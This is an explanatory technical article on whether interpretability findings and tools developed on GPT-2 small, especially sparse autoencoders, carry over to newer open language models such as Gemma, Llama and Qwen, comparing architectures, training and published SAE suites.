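# Do interpretability findings from GPT-2 hold in newer language models?

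## GPT-2 as a standard test model, and how newer models differ from it

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. In language models, they try to find which internal parts retrieve a fact, copy a name from earlier in a sentence or lead the model to refuse a request. Much of the early work used GPT-2, a set of four models that OpenAI published in 2019, especially the smallest, GPT-2 small. Today's open models, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, are mostly far larger, were trained on far more text and differ in several parts of their design. Results from GPT-2 may not hold in these models, so they need to be tested there.

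### What interpretability research does

Developers design the process that trains a model, but they don't design the mechanisms that result, and the model can work without anyone understanding them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, sets a practical standard by which researchers understand a network's decisions when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour or achieve another goal, such as controlling it. These mechanisms can be strange. For example, one small model learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) using a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards.

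Some researchers take the network apart, propose a function for each part and then test the proposal. Others start with a concept, such as grammatical number, and search for the part of the network that corresponds to it. The first approach is hard because the obvious parts are poor units of analysis. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, as do attention heads, which are described below.

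GPT-2 small suited this work partly because OpenAI published its weights. These experiments require a researcher to read and overwrite the numbers inside a running model, which commercial chat services do not allow. The model also needs little compute, and its weights take up about half a gigabyte, so a laptop can hold them. This matters when an experiment means switching off each attention head in turn over hundreds of prompts. For *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025), a single author used a 2022 Mac laptop to examine nine training runs of each of four small models, at 16 points in training. Software also came to support GPT-2 small, including TransformerLens, a widely used library for reading and editing activations. As results accumulated, researchers could test new methods on a model where others had already mapped some of the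 mechanisms.

### One token through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. For example, it splits "The cat sat on the" into five tokens. The model then looks up the last token, " the", in a table called the embedding matrix and gets a vector of 768 numbers. That vector is the same wherever " the" occurs, so to encode position, the model adds a second vector from another table, which has one row for each of 1,024 possible positions. Since " the" is the fifth token here, the model adds the fifth row.

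The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector that each token carries through the network. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer adds to the stream twice, once from an attention block and once from a feed-forward block:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(x)), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(\text{LN}(x^{\text{mid}}))$$

LN stands for LayerNorm, a rescaling step. For a vector $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it computes $\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The block works on this rescaled copy, while the stream stays unscaled. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) moved LayerNorm to the input of each block in the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, and later models have mostly kept it there.

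Attention is the only place where information passes between tokens. Each of the 12 heads in a layer turns the current token's vector into a query and the vector of every token so far into a key. The match between query $q_i$ and key $k_j$ sets a weight, which a softmax scales so that all the weights sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

The 64 is the size of each head's queries and keys. The head then computes a third projection of each earlier token, called its value. It averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the stream at " the". A head that puts most of its weight on " sat" brings information about the verb to the position where the model must predict a noun.

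The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3,072, applies a function called GELU that brings most negative values close to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 768. The 3,072 intermediate values are the neurons. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe an interpretation of this block as a memory, in which the first matrix holds patterns to detect, the second holds what to add to the stream when a pattern appears, and each neuron links one pattern to one addition.

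After the twelfth layer, the model applies a final LayerNorm and multiplies by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the two starting vectors, the outputs of 144 attention heads and the outputs of 12 feed-forward blocks. The unembedding is linear, so the logits can be split in the same way. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, a researcher can therefore calculate how much each part contributed directly to a given token's score. Much GPT-2 research relies on this method. The final LayerNorm complicates it slightly because its scale depends on the whole sum, so researchers usually hold that scale fixed.

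### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons are poor units, a researcher needs better ones, and the most common way to look for them is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small separate network. The language model stays as it is. The researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records the residual stream at some chosen layer, and trains the SAE to rebuild each recorded vector $x$ from a few active units out of many:

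$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $f$ is much longer than $x$; at 32 times the width of GPT-2 small it has 24,576 entries. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity in $f$, pushing most of its entries to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct $x$ perfectly with thousands of active units, which would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. Researchers usually fix each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making $f$ sparser, by shrinking $f$ and enlarging $W_{\text{dec}}$ to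 match. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $f$.

Each unit, with the direction that its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ adds to the reconstruction, is an SAE feature. To name one, a researcher reads the passages on which it is most active. The standard measure of accuracy is explained variance, the share of the variation in $x$ that $\hat{x}$ reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

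where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Nothing in the loss rewards a feature for making sense to a person, or for being a unit that the language model itself uses. Those are separate claims and need separate evidence. Large collections of SAEs now exist for GPT-2, Gemma and Llama.

### How three newer models differ

The table below compares GPT-2 small with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which interpretability researchers often use, and with Gemma 4 12B, a current model. The figures come from the developers' own documents: Radford and colleagues for GPT-2, *Gemma 2* (2024), *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and Google DeepMind's model card *Gemma 4 31B*, which covers the whole Gemma 4 family. Details marked with an asterisk come from the released model files.

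| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2024 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 117M in the paper; 124M by count | 2.6B | 8B | 11.95B |
| Layers | 12 | 26 | 32 | 48 |
| Width of residual stream | 768 | 2,304 | 4,096 | about 3,800, from the size of the embedding |
| Context (tokens) | 1,024 | 8,192 | 128K | 256K |
| Training data | 40 GB of text | 2 trillion tokens | about 15 trillion tokens | amount not given |
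| Position encoding | learned vector added to the token* | rotary | rotary | rotary, partial in global layers |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm before each block | RMSNorm before and after each block | RMSNorm before each block* | RMSNorm before and after each block; also on queries and keys |
| Feed-forward type | plain, GELU* | gated (GeGLU) | gated (SwiGLU) | not given |
| Attention type | 12 heads, each with its own keys and values* | grouped-query, 8 query heads to 4 key-value heads; local and global layers alternate | grouped-query, 32 query heads to 8 key-value heads | five local layers to each global one |
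| Input and output embeddings | tied* | tied | untied* | not given |
| Later training | none | instruction tuning, human feedback | instruction tuning, preference training | instruction tuning with a thinking mode |

The GPT-2 paper lists GPT-2 small at 117 million parameters, but the model's dimensions add up to about 124 million, the figure researchers now use. Nearly a third of those parameters are in the embedding matrix.

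*Rotary position embedding* rotates the query and the key inside each attention head by an angle that grows with position, so how well they match depends on how far apart the two tokens are. It adds no position vector to the residual stream. The partial form in Gemma 4's global layers rotates only a quarter of the dimensions.

*RMSNorm* divides a vector by its root mean square and, unlike LayerNorm, does not subtract the mean first. The Gemma models also apply it to the output of each block, which rescales the block's contribution before it is added to the residual stream. Gemma 4 also normalises queries and keys, which keeps the attention scores from growing too large in training.

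A *gated feed-forward layer* computes two projections of its input, applies an activation function to one, and multiplies the result by the other, so each neuron's value is a product. GeGLU and SwiGLU are versions of this layer that differ only in their activation function.

*Grouped-query attention* lets several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory on long texts. In a *local* layer, a token can attend only to a fixed number of the tokens before it, 4,096 in Gemma-2-2B and 1,024 in Gemma 4 12B. In a *global* layer, it can attend to all earlier tokens in the context.

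A model with *tied embeddings* uses one matrix both to look up tokens at the start and to score them at the end. A developer's own models can differ on this, even within one family. Alibaba used separate matrices in Qwen to improve performance, although this required more memory (*Qwen Technical Report*, 2023). In Qwen3, it tied the embeddings in models of up to 4 billion parameters but not in those of 8 billion or more (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025).

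Gemma 2 also passes its final logits through the function $30\tanh(\text{logit}/30)$, so that none can exceed 30. Splitting the logits into contributions from single heads and blocks still works, but only for their values before this function is applied.

All four models in the table use attention in every layer, but the newest Qwen models do not. According to *dQwen3.5* (2026), Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The recurrent layers, called Gated DeltaNet, compress all the preceding text into a fixed-size memory. They have no attention weights (*TokenGate*, 2026), so a claim about where a head attends cannot be tested in three quarters of the model's layers.

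### A method, a finding or a trained tool

When researchers write that a result "transfers" from GPT-2 to Llama, they may mean any of several things.

A *method* may transfer from GPT-2 to a newer model. For example, SAE training works on Llama if the same procedure, run from scratch on Llama's activations, again produces an SAE that reconstructs them accurately from few active units. The researcher may have to choose a new $\lambda$ or a larger number of units. This would show that the procedure works on both models, but not whether the two SAEs contain anything similar.

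A *finding* is a statement about how a model works, such as the claim that models recall facts in early feed-forward layers. To test a finding in a second model, researchers must first decide which of its parts correspond to those in the first. The fifth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers is about two fifths of the way through the network, as is the thirteenth of Llama-3.1-8B's 32. The result of the test therefore depends on whether "early" means a layer number or a share of the depth. Attention heads are even harder to match by number, because their order within a layer is arbitrary.

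Trott lists five ways in which two models might share a mechanism: parts in both may do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same stage of training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. An experiment in the same paper shows that models can be similar in some of these ways but much less so in others. Trott studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in the Pythia models, a research suite whose training runs are open to inspection. The experiment used nine seeds (training runs from different random starting points) of each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured how much attention each head gave to the previous token. In all of them the behaviour appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to every run accounted for 95 percent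 of the variation. Larger models showed it earlier and more strongly. The layer containing the strongest such head was much less consistent across seeds and especially across sizes, so the finding that these heads form early in training carried over far better than findings about which layer they sit in. The experiment measured only where heads attend, which is necessary for the function but does not prove that they perform it.

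Or it may be a *trained tool*, such as a particular SAE or steering direction (a vector that a researcher adds to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour). An SAE for GPT-2 small takes in 768 numbers, but the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, so the SAE can't be applied to it. Equal width would not be enough, because little in the design fixes which direction stands for what, even between two seeds of the same model. Rotating every vector in the stream and undoing the rotation in every matrix that uses it would leave the model's outputs unchanged but make a tool built for the old directions useless. (LayerNorm makes this only approximately true of GPT-2.) To move a tool between separately trained models, a researcher first has to learn a map from one stream to the other. Transfer should be easiest between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because the fine-tuned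 version starts from the base model's weights.

A method can therefore work on a new model even when the GPT-2 finding it supported does not hold there. It is also possible for a finding to hold in a model on which none of the old tools run.

### Why a failed replication is hard to explain

Suppose a researcher describes a mechanism in GPT-2 small, looks for it in Llama-3.1-8B and does not find it. Trott asks the more general question of which other models are likely to have a circuit (a set of parts that together carry out a task) identified in GPT-2, and on what grounds. Trott describes a trained model as the product of an architecture, a set of initial parameters and a body of training data. All three differ between GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, so this comparison alone cannot show that a particular design difference is the reason the mechanism was not found.

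Size alone could explain the missing mechanism. Llama-3.1-8B has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and 1,024 attention heads to GPT-2's 144, so a job that one head does in GPT-2 might be spread over a dozen heads in Llama.

Differences in training data could also explain why a finding from GPT-2 doesn't hold in a newer model. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, which is about 10 billion tokens at roughly four characters per token. Llama 3 was trained on about 1,500 times as many. Radford and colleagues built GPT-2's dataset from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and removed every Wikipedia article, which may matter for findings about how the model recalls facts. About a quarter of Llama 3's training mix was mathematics and reasoning, and another 17 percent was code.

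Newer models also differ from GPT-2 in how they are trained. GPT-2 learned only to predict text, whereas most people use a version of Llama that Meta trained further to follow instructions. Researchers can avoid part of this difference by studying base models, which developers often release alongside the tuned ones, but even base models can differ from GPT-2 in their training. *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a stage of base-model training on about 5 trillion tokens, with extra reasoning and synthetic text. The base version of Gemma-2-2B learned by distillation, which means matching the probabilities of a larger model instead of predicting the actual next token.

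The developers' own experiments give some idea of how much such choices affect performance. For *Gemma 2*, Google trained two 9-billion-parameter models, one with ordinary attention and one with grouped-query attention, and their average benchmark scores were 50.3 and 50.8. In a separate test on a 2-billion-parameter model, distillation raised the average from 60.3 to 67.7. The two tests used different benchmarks and model sizes, so the comparison is rough, but here the training method made far more difference than the type of attention. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* likewise attributes the gains over Llama 2 mainly to better data and larger scale, and describes the architecture as little changed. These results don't show whether the models work the same way internally, because two models can earn the same score while dividing the work quite differently among their attention heads.

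Even a developer with full control of training may be unable to tell what caused a difference between two models, and an outside researcher comparing GPT-2 with Llama has much less evidence. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares Qwen's mixture of recurrent and attention layers with a model that uses full attention throughout. It reports that the mixture did better on eight of nine benchmarks, but cautions that these results do not isolate which component produced each improvement.

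Some findings fail to carry over for architectural reasons that are clear without an experiment. Llama has no table of position vectors, so a claim about the shape of that table cannot apply to it. In other cases, identifying the cause requires comparisons that hold more things constant. Training one model from several random seeds shows how much varies by chance. If a mechanism appears in only some seeds of GPT-2, its absence from Llama is unsurprising. Comparing different sizes within one model family shows the effect of scale, provided that the developer kept the data the same. Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows the effect of later training. Testing architecture directly requires two models that differ in a single component and have the same data and training. Such pairs are scarce because someone has to pay to train both models.

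Successful replications are easier to interpret than failed ones. If a finding from GPT-2 small holds in Llama-3.1-8B, then the combined changes in size, data, training and design did not remove it, and we can conclude this without separating their effects.

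## Sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2, Gemma and Llama

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on small models such as Pythia and GPT-2 small, and have since trained them on every layer of several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Developers had to rescale the activations, change how they enforce sparsity and use far more compute, but so far no difference in architecture has stopped SAE training from working. Findings about how useful the features are have also largely carried over, including many unfavourable ones. SAE features did worse than simpler tools in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2.

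### From Pythia and GPT-2 small to GPT-4

The SAEs of 2023 used the ReLU function and an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., *Gemma Scope*, 2024). Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on Pythia models. In 2024 Joseph Bloom released an SAE for every layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream, each with 24,576 features. Many later comparisons use these SAEs to represent GPT-2.

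In the same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, which covers both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest feature activations instead of using a sparsity penalty. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) lists Gao's GPT-4 SAEs as having up to 16 million features and covering a single layer, five sixths of the way through the model. The same training method therefore worked on models of very different sizes. Outside researchers could do little with the GPT-4 part of this work, though, because they don't have access to GPT-4's activations.

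Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reconstruct activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity. Zhengfu He and colleagues repeated the comparison on four layers spaced through Llama-3.1-8B, keeping all other settings the same. The TopK SAEs reconstructed activations as well as the ReLU SAEs or better, with about 50 active features per token instead of about 150. So a finding about SAEs, as well as the method for training them, carried over to a newer model.

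### Why the scale of activations matters

A researcher who copies the settings of a GPT-2 SAE to another model may get a much less sparse SAE, simply because the second model's activations are larger numbers. Suppose that every activation vector $x$ grows by a factor $c$. The SAE can reconstruct the larger vectors just as well by making its feature activations $c$ times larger. The loss then becomes

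$$c^2\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + c\,\lambda\sum_i f_i \;=\; c^2\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\sum_i f_i\right)$$

If activations grow tenfold, the squared error grows a hundredfold but the L1 penalty grows only tenfold, so the old $\lambda$ acts like a $\lambda$ one tenth the size.

Scaling up an activation vector can make more SAE features active, even though the vector's direction doesn't change. Suppose the SAE's directions are at right angles to each other, and an activation vector has a component $a$ along one of them. The feature value $f$ that minimises the loss $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$ is $a-\lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. If $\lambda=1$ and the vector has components 3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.04, only the first exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so one feature is active, with a value of 2.5. Multiplying the vector by ten gives components of 30, 4, 3 and 0.4,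 so three features are active. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 moves the threshold to 5 and reduces the number of active features to one.

(The example also shows a second problem with the L1 penalty. The surviving feature has a value of 2.5 when its true component is 3, because the penalty shrinks every active feature. TopK has no penalty and avoids this.)

Differences of this size occur even within one model. Lieberum et al. report that raw activations in Gemma 2 can vary in size by several orders of magnitude between layers and between places within a layer. They therefore divide all activations from one place by a fixed number, chosen to make their mean squared length one. He et al. scale Llama's activations to an average length of $\sqrt{4096}=64$, the square root of the residual stream's width. After training, both teams fold the scaling factor into the SAE's weights so users can apply the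 SAE to unscaled activations.

This step mattered more for Gemma Scope than for the early SAEs, because Gemma Scope replaced the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which counts the active features. That count does not grow with the size of the activations, but the squared error does, so activations ten times larger would make the penalty a hundred times weaker relative to the error.

Keeping only the $k$ largest units (TopK) also avoids the problem, because multiplying all the units' values by ten doesn't change which are largest, and there is no penalty for the squared error to outweigh. He et al. use TopK but still normalise, so that their other training settings suit every part of the model. Neither TopK nor normalisation helps with the few tokens, usually the first in a text, whose activations are far larger than all others, so the newer SAEs are trained without them.

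### Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and their successors

*Gemma Scope* covers every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. In each layer of the two smaller models, Lieberum and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. SAEs with about 16,000 features were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with a million features on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion, which is nearly the size of GPT-2's whole training set. The project used more than a fifth of the compute used to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

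Gemma Scope's SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero below a threshold and leaves it unchanged above. Each feature has its own learned threshold, and the number of active features can vary from token to token, which TopK does not allow. Gemma 2's architecture required only a small decision about whether to reconstruct the feed-forward output before or after the model's extra normalisation step. The team chose the normalised output, which is what the model adds to the residual stream.

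*Llama Scope* has 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, one for each combination of 32 layers, four places in each layer and two sizes (32,000 and 128,000 features). At one of the four places, the SAE is a transcoder, a variant that reads the input of a feed-forward block and predicts its output. He et al. begin training with up to 4,096 features active at once, the number of dimensions in the residual stream. They reduce this limit to $k$ over the first tenth of the run, because some features otherwise stay unused until halfway through. After training, they replace the TopK rule with a fixed threshold that gives $k$ active features on average.

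McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* on five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They kept most of the earlier procedure but changed the sparsity penalty. The new penalty grows with the squared distance between the number of active features and a chosen target, and an extra term discourages features that are active very often. With a strong version of that term, no feature was active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Frequently active features were slightly harder to explain in an automated test on Gemma 3 1B. In this test, a language model writes a description of a feature from example texts, then uses that description to predict which other texts activate the feature.

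Alibaba's Qwen team trained SAEs on the models least like GPT-2 in design. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides residual-stream SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Some of these are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. The method also works in Qwen3.5's recurrent layers, because they add their output to the residual stream as attention layers do. Almost all of the SAEs ended training with a negligible number of dead features (ones that never activate).

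| | Bloom's GPT-2 set | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Language models | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, part of 27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3: 270M to 27B | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B |
| Features per SAE | 24,576 | 16K to 1M | 32K or 128K | 16K to 1M | 32K to 128K |
| Sparsity rule | ReLU with L1 penalty | JumpReLU with L0 penalty | TopK, later a threshold | JumpReLU with a target count | TopK, 50 or 100 |
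| Places in each layer | residual stream | residual stream, attention, feed-forward | residual stream, attention, feed-forward, transcoder | residual stream, attention, feed-forward, transcoder | residual stream |

A trained SAE may work poorly on the text a researcher cares about. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) used three of these suites to study how models choose the language they write in. It measured how well each SAE reconstructed the model's vector at the last token of a prompt. The score was one minus the ratio of the error's length to the original vector's length. Gemma Scope 2 scored 0.90 to 0.96 on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, Qwen-Scope scored 0.45 to 0.73 on Qwen3.5-9B, and Llama Scope scored 0.26 to 0.55 on Llama-3.1-8B. At Llama Scope's lowest score, the error was about three quarters as long as the original vector.

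These results don't show that Llama is harder to decompose than Gemma, because the SAEs also differed. The Gemma SAEs had 262,000 features, about 100 times the width of that model's residual stream. Qwen-Scope's SAEs for the 9B model have 16 times the width, and Llama Scope's have 8 or 32 times. The Gemma SAEs also used more active features per token, about 100 to 150. In addition, the prompts were mostly lists of example translations ending in a colon, which may have resembled one suite's training text more than another's.

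Even the formula for explained variance, the standard measure of reconstruction quality, differs between suites. Llama Scope (He et al.) calculates it as one minus the squared error divided by the squared length of the activations, without first subtracting their mean. Suppose the squared length is 100, half of it comes from the mean vector, and the squared error is 10. This formula gives 0.90, but the usual one gives $1-10/50=0.80$. A figure for Llama Scope therefore can't be compared with one for GPT-2 without checking that both use the same formula. A second common measure, which is easier to compare, is how much worse the model predicts the next token when researchers replace the original activation with its reconstruction.

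### Do the same kinds of SAE come out best?

*SAEBench* (2025) is a collection of tests that evaluate SAEs on more than reconstruction. Some measure whether a few features are enough to classify a text, or whether switching features off removes a piece of knowledge. Another measures feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant examples because a more specific feature activates instead. The project trained SAEs of many designs on Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, and on Gemma-2-2B.

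Its main finding was that better reconstruction does not reliably bring better results on the practical tests. The clearest example is Matryoshka SAEs, which reconstruct activations slightly worse than other designs but do better at keeping concepts apart. They are trained to reconstruct the activation from the first part of the feature list without the rest, which encourages general features to stay general. The ranking of designs depends on the test even within a single model. A design that leads on reconstruction in Pythia-160M may therefore be a poor choice for Gemma-2-2B, possibly only because it is being judged on a different test.

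The choice of SAE can also change what researchers conclude about the language model. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the simplest features, those that respond to a single word. They removed one such feature at a time from the residual stream and measured the change in the model's score for that word. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested across newer models, this lowered the score more than removing comparable features of other kinds did. They found the same result in the one layer of GPT-2 small they tested, so this basic finding holds widely.

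To test whether other features make up for the loss, they then checked whether the word's rank in the model's predictions stayed within twice its earlier value. On Gemma-3-1B, the rank stayed within that limit for 91 percent of features from Google's SAEs, but only for 68 percent of features from SAEs that independent researchers had trained with a variant of TopK. Between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with Google's SAEs for both, the share fell only from 71 to 62 percent, so the choice of SAE made a bigger difference here than a fourfold increase in the model's size.

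Cho and colleagues attribute the split to training methods, because a more controlled test of two activation functions on Gemma-2-2B did not reproduce it. They also report that the rank held for 96 to 98 percent of Llama Scope features. This is weaker evidence because the Llama Scope results come from Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same design, so the language model changes along with the SAE.

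### GPT-2 small beside Gemma 2 9B

A post on the forum LessWrong, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, compares GPT-2 small with Gemma-2-9B, using Bloom's SAEs for the first and Gemma Scope for the second. Its author wrote 241 sets of short texts. Each set expresses one idea in two or three forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". For each form of each idea, the author picked out specialist features, which are strongly active on that kind of text and rarely active on unrelated kinds.

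Pairs such as "8-3" and "Eight minus three" shared few specialist features in either model, though they should share most of them if the features responded to meaning. The author measured overlap by dividing the number of features that two lists have in common by the number that appear in at least one. The average was 0.151 in GPT-2 small and 0.181 in Gemma-2-9B, which is slightly more than one shared feature between lists of five. In GPT-2, 6 of 19 pairs had no specialist in common, as did 7 of 19 in Gemma. Specialist features therefore mostly tracked the form of a text in the newer model too, at least for these texts.

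The models looked very different on another measure, the overlap between the features most active on different forms of the same topic. Of the 20 most active features for each form, whether or not they were specialists, 18.9 percent in GPT-2 small and 60.3 percent in Gemma-2-9B were also in the top 20 for other forms of that topic. The post links this to Gemma's denser activity. A given text activates 7 to 38 percent of all features in Gemma, compared with about 1 percent in GPT-2.

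The title attributes such differences to model size, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of other differences between the models and their SAEs. Gemma-2-9B has about 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and it also differs in its tokenizer, its training data and nearly every part of its architecture. Bloom's SAEs have 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, while Gemma Scope's SAEs for the layers in question come in two sizes, with about 5 and 37 times as many. Bloom's were trained with an L1 penalty and Gemma Scope's with an L0 penalty, on different text.

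Activation scale also affects this comparison, because features had to reach the same cut-off of 5.0 in both models to count as strongly active. The released Gemma Scope SAEs take unscaled activations, so their feature values depend on the size of Gemma's activations, and the cut-off may be stricter in one model than in the other. The density figures are also odd. Seven percent of even the smaller Gemma SAE is more than 1,100 features, but Lieberum and colleagues plot sparsity levels from about 10 to about 1,000 features per token. Some of the difference may come from adding up features over all the tokens of a text, or from including the start-of-text token, which these SAEs were not trained on.

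Comparing models within one family is safer. Cho and colleagues found that single-word features made up 0.47 percent of an SAE's width in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14 percent in Gemma-2-9B, with the same tokenizer, SAE recipe and number of features. The figure for GPT-2 small was 1.48 percent, which is consistent with a decline with size but is weak evidence for it, because GPT-2 small differs from the Gemma models in many other ways. Cho and colleagues also found that 91 percent of the single-word features in GPT-2 small were in the first layer, a result that did not carry over to the Gemma models, where these features were spread over the first five layers.

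### Base-model SAEs on fine-tuned models

Popular open models have many thousands of fine-tuned versions, and nobody will train new SAEs for each one, so it would save a great deal of money if the base model's SAEs still worked on them. A student project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested this on two pairs of models without adjusting the SAEs. One pair was the first-generation Gemma-2b and a version tuned on Python code, and the other was Mistral-7B and a version tuned on mathematics.

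| | Gemma-2b, base | Gemma-2b, Python | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per token | 53.6 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 90.2 |
| Explained variance | 0.97 | −10.27 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Increase in next-token loss | 0.51 | 4.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The Mistral SAE lost some accuracy but remained usable, while the Gemma SAE failed completely. Its explained variance of −10.27 means its squared error was about 11 times the variance of the activations, so always guessing the average activation would have been far more accurate. The Gemma SAE had reconstructed its base model's activations better than the Mistral SAE had, so reconstruction quality on the base model did not predict this failure.

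A quick check did show a warning sign for Gemma. Before applying the SAEs, the project ran the same text through both models in each pair and compared their activations at the relevant layer. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.96 for Mistral and only 0.67 for Gemma. A typical feature's activations in the base and tuned models had a correlation of 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, though about a tenth of the Gemma features still exceeded 0.8.

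The amount of tuning might explain the failure, but architecture cannot, because tuning left it unchanged in both pairs. The Python model was tuned from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, so it was two steps away from the base model, while the Mistral model was only one step away. Kissane and colleagues had found earlier that the weights of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2b are unusually far from those of its base model, and that SAEs failed to transfer even across that first step, though they did transfer in most of the other models examined. All of the student project's tests used general text like the SAEs' training data, so the results may be different on code and mathematics, where people would use these models.

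Google has since built on this partial transfer to make SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3. McDougall and colleagues started from the base-model SAEs and trained them further on conversations in which the chat models had written the responses. They report that this converges faster than training from scratch and lets researchers compare the features before and after tuning. These problems could not have appeared in work on GPT-2 small, because OpenAI released it only as a base model.

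### What the features are good for

An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately may still divide them into unhelpful features. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) saw signs of this in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, which tested whether SAE features represent a city's country and continent separately. They used RAVEL, a test that transplants selected feature values from one city to another. If the right features are moved from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. The score averages two parts, which *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes as Cause (whether the intended attribute changes) and Isolation (whether the others stay the same).

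Chaudhary and Geiger tested four publicly available SAEs, training a selector to pick the best features in each. The SAEs struggled to match the result from selecting neurons directly, without an SAE. None came close to distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to find the directions that control an attribute. The RAVEL paper tested Llama-2-7B, where a similar supervised method also gave the best results. Poor separation of attributes is therefore not limited to GPT-2, although newer designs such as Matryoshka SAEs have narrowed the gap.

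Gemma 2 shows a similar pattern on a more abstract concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from its accompanying passage. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 features on the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model, and chose features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. On other SQuAD questions, the best single features were right about 80 percent of the time, while a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the residual stream, reached about 90 percent. The probe had an advantage because it fits a weight for each of the stream's 3,584 dimensions, while the feature-based classifier fits only a scale and an offset.

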